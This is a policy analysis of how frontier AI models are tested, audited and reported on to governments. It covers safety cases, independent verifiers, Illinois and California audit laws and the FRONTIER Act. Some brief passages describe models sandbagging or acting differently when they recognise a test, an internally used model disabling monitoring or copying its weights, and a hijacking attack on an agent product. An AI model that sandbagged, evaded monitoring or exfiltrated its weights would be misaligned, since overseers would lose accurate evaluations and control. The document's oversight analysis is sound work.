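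The Code requires testers to be as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have when deployed. Testers must also have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model can refuse a request even when it has the knowledge to answer.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with good elicitation. If a model does something dangerous in 1 run out of 1,000, a tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the behaviour. Once customers run the model a million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day. More test runs help, but no number of tests can prove that an ability or tendency is absent.

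A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, because test tasks often look artificial, with invented company names and unrealistically convenient files. It may then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, its score is a poor guide to what it will do for customers. The Code counts sandbagging as a form of deception and requires methods that minimise it. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or fine-tune it on similar tasks to see whether its score suddenly rises. None of these methods is conclusive. For example, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

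Finally, good tests take time that companies may not want to spend. Staff have to design the tasks, find software errors, run the model repeatedly and read the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A competitor may release its own model in that time, and because the figure is only an example, a company can argue that it needed less. Developers also often keep improving a model until shortly before release, so customers may receive a more capable version than the one staff tested.

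### Safety cases and other remedies

Some of these problems have fairly direct remedies. A company can widen its safety margin when its tests were short or its elicitation was weak. It can release a model to a few customers first and watch how they use it, or bring in outside evaluators who have no stake in the launch date. Regulators can set a minimum testing period. But more tests alone do not show how the results support releasing the model.

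A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one, so a reader can see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

For the virus scenario, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not significantly help a small group build a biological weapon. The developer could support it by arguing that the model is too weak to help, even without safeguards. An uplift study on the unrestricted version would then be the main evidence, and the argument would fail if the testers had elicited the model badly. If the model can help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop the group. This takes more evidence:

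- red-teamers with realistic skills and enough time could not get the dangerous instructions;
- attackers are unlikely to steal the weights and remove the safeguards;
- staff would notice a new way around the safeguards and close it before anyone could do serious harm.

A reviewer can challenge each claim in a safety case separately. If hundreds of employees could copy the model's weights, the case would fail despite excellent red-teaming results. Even a long list of benchmark scores could hide that weakness.

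The Code already requires much of this reasoning, though not a formal safety case. A signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is especially useful because it commits the company in advance. If a developer states that its case depends on the model being unable to complete a certain laboratory task, and a later test shows that the model can, the developer can't easily claim that nothing has changed.

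The developer writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed. Its staff may look harder for evidence that supports the release than for scenarios they have missed, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Safety cases work better in industries where engineers have decades of accident records and know how often a valve or a pump fails. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test, so someone has to judge whether the assumptions in its safety case are credible, even when they are clearly stated.

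## Outside verification: auditors, licensed verifiers and government testers

Unless an outsider examines the evidence, a company that writes its own safety case is also the only judge of it. Suppose a developer's framework requires a human uplift study before every release, and forbids release if the model raises volunteers' success rate by 15 percentage points or more. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether staff ran the study and obeyed the result. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether 15 points is a sensible limit and whether the safeguards are strong enough. In an independent model evaluation, outsiders test the model themselves and may measure an uplift of 20 points where the company measured 10.

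A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A developer that set its own limit at 60 points could release a dangerous model and still pass every compliance audit. Testers who measure 20 points learn something important about the model, but they don't learn whether the company broke its own rules.

| Check | Question | Who does it | Access | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
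| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its framework? | A private auditor that the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | The developer, then officials and the public in redacted form |
| Adequacy assessment | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? | Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier | The same, on a continuing basis | The developer and the federal government at the same time; the public in redacted form |
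| Independent model evaluation | What can the model do? | Outside specialists or a government institute | The model, preferably with few safeguards | The developer, and the agency that supervises it or runs the tests |

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, a problem that applies to outsiders' tests as well as the company's.

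### External evaluators under the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to test their own models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and secure systems of their own. They must also agree to protect the company's confidential information.

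The company must give evaluators enough time, information and access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. It may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could use them to train its next model to do well on those questions.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

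Allowing a company to forgo outside evaluation when its search for an evaluator fails is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it is easy to abuse. A company could advertise a short contract at a low fee, receive no good applications, and release the model after relying only on its own tests. The AI Office would have to judge from the company's report whether the search was genuine.

After release, a signatory must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, and may not retaliate against those who test it responsibly and publish what they find. The signatory reviews its own adherence to its framework every year, and the Code does not require an outside compliance audit.

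### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party for a compliance audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, such as a rule that someone outside the product team must approve a release.

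Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says the auditor examines compliance with the whole Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the same and adds that the test is whether the developer has "substantially complied". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of only the Act's framework requirements. On the broader reading, the auditor would also check whether the company reported incidents on time and published accurate transparency reports.

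The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and share the report with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Readers will therefore learn whether the company kept its promises, but not necessarily whether those promises were adequate.

California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use third parties. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's version called for one audit when a developer first became large enough. But Davis Wright Tremaine finds no audit requirement in New York's law, and neither does Latham in its comparison, so the news report probably describes an earlier draft or is mistaken.

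TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed the audit clause in Illinois, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. The complaint has some force when a developer promises "appropriate" testing in its framework, since two auditors could disagree about whether five days was appropriate. But developers write their own frameworks and can make them precise, for example by promising 20 business days of testing, which an auditor can check from the dates.

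### California's registry and designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI models, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from such a company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

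The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO, taking account of factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

Legislators removed the main reward for using a verifier. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records successive drafts, shows that courts would once have presumed, in a lawsuit over injury or damage, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The injured person could have rebutted that presumption. In the final law, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but is not conclusive. This is safer for the public while nobody knows how good the verifiers are, but it leaves developers with little reason to pay for one.

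The final law is also unclear about what an IVO should measure a company against. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, included assessments under an "advanced safety standard", but the final law drops that phrase. The only audit it defines, a "covered audit", checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, even though California will designate IVOs for their skill in judging risk.

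The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements, so legislators evidently expect accounting firms to enter this market.

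AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker. A 2025 draft barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. This does little to remove an auditor's incentive to be agreeable to a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that they hope to join later.

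These laws may matter mainly as preparation for mandatory audits. In an analysis by MLex (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum calls them the first step towards audit requirements and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If California later requires audits, it will already have a list of auditors and rules for their conduct.

### Audits and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

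The pending federal bill would require both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. According to the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, every large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would describe and explain any material departures from the framework and recommend improvements. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

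The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. But the developer could require it to work on site and could restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor that can't take notes will find it hard to compare two departments' accounts of the same test, and even harder to defend its findings if the developer disputes them.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including safeguards for models they use only internally. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe and check corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

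The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO misled the government, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if the safeguards of a model it had verified proved inadequate, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception protects a verifier whose client ignored its advice. It also gives every verifier a reason to list as many weaknesses as it can, in case one of them later causes a failure, and a developer given a long list may struggle to identify the few recommendations that matter.

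An IVO would have stronger access rights than a compliance auditor. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections to the IVO, which would then have seven days to give an opinion on them. The developer would submit that opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching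 that conclusion.

If an IVO determined that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for this procedure. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order.

For less urgent problems, the bill requires developers to describe their response but does not expressly require them to make the corrections an IVO recommends. Regulations would specify when correction is mandatory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology identifies this as the central problem of outside testing, arguing in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools back them up.

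The bill's timetable depends on the supply of verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with the capacity to accept the work is licensed. The duty would never take effect if nobody qualified for a licence, and even if the first licence were issued on the day the rules appeared, it might not take effect until about 18 months after enactment.

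IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take on work that could expose them to claims for billions of dollars. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk little beyond its licence and reputation. A middle course would be to cap damages for negligence and require verifiers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the quality of the verifiers' work.

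### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The test that an IVO would apply, that expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, can be put as a formula. Write B for the expected benefit each year, L for the loss if a catastrophe happens, and p for its probability each year. The model passes if

B > pL, or equivalently p < B/L

Suppose a model brings benefits worth 20 billion dollars a year and could contribute to a disaster costing 1 trillion. It passes if the yearly probability of that disaster is below 2 percent. A 1 percent chance each year would therefore be acceptable, although hardly anyone would accept that risk from a power plant.

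The result also depends on whether the benefit is the new model's total benefit or only what it adds over the previous model, which the bill does not specify. Customers could do much of the same work with the previous model, so the added benefit may be only 2 billion dollars. The limit would then be 0.2 percent, and a model with a 1 percent risk would fail.

No one seems well placed to estimate B. The developer knows its sales and how people use its models, but it wants a high figure. Economists could try to estimate the value to customers, but for an unreleased model they would have to forecast its success. The bill requires applicants for an IVO licence to explain how they will assess safeguards, but not how they will measure benefits.

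Estimating p, the yearly probability of a disaster, requires knowledge from different organisations. Red-teamers know how easily they got past a model's safeguards, biologists know which laboratory steps beginners tend to get wrong, and intelligence agencies know something about who is trying to build a weapon. Even with all this knowledge, one competent verifier might estimate p at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected loss is 1 billion dollars a year on the first estimate and 10 million on the second.

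The standard's defenders can reply that every decision to release a model weighs benefits against risks, and that it is better to do so openly. A rule that allowed no risk would forbid every capable model. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against side effects, but they usually have data from controlled trials on thousands of patients, and no such trial is possible for a catastrophe.

The standard also fails to require cheap precautions. Once a model's benefits exceeded its risks, an IVO applying the definition literally could not fault the developer for leaving out a million-dollar filter that would halve the remaining danger. British workplace safety law handles this better because it requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Under Secretary could partly repair the bill by setting minimum requirements for assessments, such as particular tests and a minimum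 resistance to attack. Verifiers would then spend most of their time on questions they can settle with evidence.

### Government testers

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income and can use classified information about weapons and attackers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements, and the two institutes have tested some models together.

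In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Because this is the company's own account of a success, it offers little evidence about cases in which a developer and a tester disagreed.

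Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can limit the access it gives, submit a model late or withdraw. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps testing voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

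Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if asked, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so a developer could take part, get alarming results and still lawfully release the model unless Congress later adopted a stricter scheme.

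The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would go further. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, and could take another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

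The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers. But it would also allow the release of a model that nobody had finished testing, most likely when several companies submit models in the same month. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good argument for having the NSA test models for weapons-related abilities, since the test questions may be secret. It does not apply to loss of control or poor internal governance, where an intelligence agency has no obvious advantage.

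Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would combine these approaches. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met federal safety standards. Auditing against a federal standard would avoid the weakness of the Illinois scheme, in which auditors check developers against rules the developers wrote themselves.

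### The pledges and accord of September 2026

Developers made new promises while Congress debated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can watch staff make decisions and notice when a deadline shortens a test, whereas a visiting auditor mainly sees what the company wrote down. But embedded evaluators may come to think like the company's staff.

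On 29 September President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor of internal controls can check whether a company follows its procedures, but the accord does not make anyone outside the company responsible for deciding whether those procedures are good enough.

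Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Attention in Congress returned to binding rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast says the bill would embed outside evaluators in the laboratories, but the text requires only continuing assessment and prompt access on request. At the end of November, the outlet's questions for the next Congress still included who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

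### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor and pays it. The federal bill and California's SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to please the developer, which can hire someone else next year if the report is harsh.

A randomised trial in India tested how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, the researchers studied 473 plants, about half of which they randomly moved to a different system:

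- the regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool;
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Their auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

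The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the terms of employment caused the false reports. But the plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Legislators may be willing to check auditors' work but not to stop companies from choosing their auditors, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

AI auditors would also have an incentive to keep their clients, and a ban on result-dependent fees alone would not remove it. Other parts of the trial apply less well to AI. A dishonest auditor is harder to catch because no instrument measures whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, whereas a technician can check an auditor's reading by measuring the chimney again. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while California's law covers only a handful of companies. If only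 three firms can assess them, random assignment will often send the same firm back to the same company. But journalists and researchers pay far more attention to large developers than to a textile plant, so an absurdly favourable report is more likely to embarrass its writer.

Legislators could adapt the package by having a regulator charge developers a levy, choose an auditor for each from a licensed list, and change the assignment every few years. The FRONTIER Act already includes something like the repeated measurements, because it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The extra assessment would work best if a different IVO did it. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report annually on the market for IVOs and how independent they are. These reports could reveal a problem, but only after developers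 and verifiers had become used to each other.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made when decisions are taken. If a company decides to ignore a worrying test result, an auditor who arrives months later will know only what someone wrote down. The bill makes developers keep audit reports for years. A duty to record each release decision when it is made, with the evidence and any staff objections, would cost little and make later audits more reliable.

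### Cost, scarce expertise and leaks

Developers object that audits are expensive. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company just above Illinois's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. It is nearly 30 percent for a company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, with about $17 million in yearly revenue, although that company would also be spending about $333 million a year on AI. Any company in these categories could afford the audit, but the expense would be harder on the smaller ones. A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", in which rules protect established companies because they can most easily afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act limits this effect by requiring the adequacy assessment only for very large developers.

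The state has costs too. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the auditor scheme, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees can cover some of this, but with few auditors on the list, each would pay a high fee.

The shortage of experts is a harder problem than funding. Most of the people best able to test a frontier model work for developers, have worked for them, or might want to. A strict rule on independence from the AI industry could exclude many of them, but a loose one would not ensure independence. Hiring them as auditors could also take them away from safety work inside the companies. The shortage affects compliance audits least, since an experienced accountant with some technical help can check whether staff followed a procedure. The FRONTIER Act lets an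 IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, so one virologist could work on several assessments. Even so, legislators who make adequacy assessments compulsory before there are enough good assessors may get confident reports from people who cannot judge the evidence.

An outsider who can see a developer's security arrangements or test results becomes a target for spies and thieves. Model evaluators usually don't need a copy of the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A compliance auditor can read sensitive documents in a locked room. An IVO that assesses security needs to know more, including where the defences are weak. Its staff should meet security standards comparable to the developer's own, which will raise the price of assessments and exclude some small non-profit evaluators. A developer's own employees can also leak the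 weights, so keeping outsiders away would not make them safe, and an outside reviewer may be the first to notice that too many employees have access.

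## Giving risk assessments and compliance reports to government

Governments also want to see some of the evidence that developers show to auditors and verifiers. Several laws therefore require developers to report to an agency at fixed intervals or around a model's release, even if nothing has gone wrong.

These reports are separate from the transparency reports that developers publish. In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty covers only models that a company makes available to others, so a company need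 not publish a transparency report for a model that only its own researchers use.

| Regime | Report to government | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A transparency report with each new model; nothing from the summaries |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Framework and model report, to the AI Office | Framework within five business days of completion; model report by release | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
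| New York RAISE Act | Internal-use summaries and ownership details, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly, from 2028 | A summary and a redacted copy |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk assessment and mitigation, to the Ministry of Science and ICT | As the ministry prescribes | No published framework |
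| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Audit report, to federal officials and participating states | Yearly | A summary, a redacted copy and transparency reports |

### California's summaries of internal use

A large developer might let a new model write and run code on the company's own network, and have staff assess whether the model could switch off the monitoring software or copy its weights to an outside server. The company must then send a summary of that assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

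The company can replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The act doesn't require the office to approve the schedule, so a company could choose to report once a year and leave the state to argue that this is unreasonable. The act sets no length or list of contents, so one company could send twenty pages and another could send a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that made no assessments in a quarter doesn't seem to have to send anything.

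Legislators first planned to make these assessments public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments replaced the duty to publish them with confidential summaries. A company may write more frankly if competitors and critics will not read the result, but then nobody outside the government can point out weak arguments.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs companies to a secure portal, which appears under the office's cybersecurity centre. The portal was not ready at first, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide for company lawyers, advises using the contact details on the office's website in the meantime.

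The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The act lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. Legislators might therefore never learn what the summaries contain, even in anonymized form, although one purpose of the law was to give them better evidence. They could fix this easily by requiring the annual report to include a few aggregate findings.

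### Model reports in the EU

The EU's AI Office can get much more detail. Every provider of a general-purpose model, unless the open-source exemption applies, must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, compute and energy use. If the model has systemic risk, the documentation must also cover the provider's evaluation methods and results. Providers must give the AI Office this documentation when it asks, but they don't file it routinely.

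A company that has signed the Code of Practice also sends documents to the AI Office without being asked. It sends its safety framework within five business days of completing it, and a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. In the model report, the company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and documents its tests and safeguards. It must include any reports from outside evaluators and random samples of its test questions and answers.

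The samples let an official see why a model got its score. If a model fails 80 percent of a set of virology questions, the samples may show whether it was unable to answer them or was able to but refused. If it refused, someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would have a far more dangerous model than the score suggests.

The AI Office receives the reports without redactions, except those that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Customers could then use a model for three weeks before officials receive the full report. Even an on-time report may arrive on the day of release, so officials will mostly use it to supervise models that are already on the market.

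Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this approach with California's, which requires companies to publish such information. EU law therefore gives the regulator more information than Californian law does but guarantees the public less. Europeans can still read the Californian reports, since companies post them online.

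### New York, South Korea and the federal bill

New York's amended act follows California's closely. Large developers will send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, and details of their ownership, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience handling confidential company reports, though it has much less experience with AI.

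South Korea requires companies above its compute threshold to submit the results of their work on identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The ministry can specify what a submission must contain, which makes it easier to prevent the one-paragraph summaries that California's wording permits.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's yearly audit report would go to the Under Secretary for AI Security, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. For very large developers, the Under Secretary would also receive the verifier's reports, so officials could compare them with the company's own account and ask about any differences.

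### The attempt to use the Defense Production Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created an earlier federal reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

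The Commerce Department began by surveying companies. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months, and the same would have applied to large computing clusters. The bureau would then have sent questions about the four subjects in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

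The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies would be covered and that they would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is roughly 330 hours per company, or two months' work for one employee, and the cost of that work is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

More seriously, critics doubted that a Korean War statute, written to secure military supplies, gave the government legal authority to monitor commercial software. Supporters could answer that the government needs to know about models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons, and that the Act has long allowed surveys of industries important to defence. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

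Unlike California's law, the proposal included notice of training runs before they started and a routine in which officials asked questions after the first report. But it depended on an executive order, so a new president could end it in a day, while repealing California's reporting duty would require the legislature to pass a new statute.

### Redaction and the danger of theft

When a Californian developer publishes its framework or a transparency report, it may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Investigators can therefore check later whether the developer was honest about what it removed.

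A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A new training method can easily qualify. A finding that a model raised volunteers' success at a laboratory task by 12 percentage points is less likely to qualify, since a competitor could do little with the number. For safety, a company could reasonably remove the exact laboratory steps the model helped with and leave the result. The FRONTIER Act would also allow redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could use this phrase to hide details that would help an attacker, but also to hide weaknesses in its safeguards.

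Redaction can also limit what elected officials learn. According to CalMatters (2025), incident reports passed to California's legislators and governor may omit material that companies call trade secrets.

Reports that a government keeps from the public can still be stolen. An unredacted report might reveal which prompts defeat a model's safeguards, or which of its dangerous abilities the developer cannot yet control. Together, such reports from every leading developer would show the weak points of the whole industry. In January 2024 intruders broke into an online tool in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken the data, but it had to warn the plants that the intruders might have seen it.

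California has at least given its portal to an agency with expertise in hacking, the state's cybersecurity centre. The state recently expanded the centre's role as its hub for intelligence on cyber threats (Governor of California, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, every state that opted in would hold another copy of the audit reports, and a thief would need to breach only the least secure office. It would be better to keep the most dangerous details on the developer's premises and let cleared officials read them there. That would make thefts from government less likely, but it would also make it harder for officials to compare companies.

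### Sharing between companies

None of these laws requires developers to tell one another about dangers, although the White House commitments and the Japanese draft both included such a duty. Such warnings matter because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model. California's act lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, but does not expressly let them pass the reports to other developers.

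The companies do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share, or how quickly.

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors, because it forbids them to agree on prices or on limits to what they sell. Warning each other about a particular prompt should cause no difficulty. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But if three developers compared test results and agreed to hold back their next models until safeguards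 improved, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might find the agreement illegal whatever the motive. Exchanging release dates or training plans would also be risky, because companies could use that information to compete less.

A legislature could exempt narrowly defined safety information from antitrust law, or have an agency collect warnings and pass them on without naming the source. Using an agency would give the companies fewer chances to discuss commercial plans, but warnings that should be passed on within hours might be delayed until an official read them.

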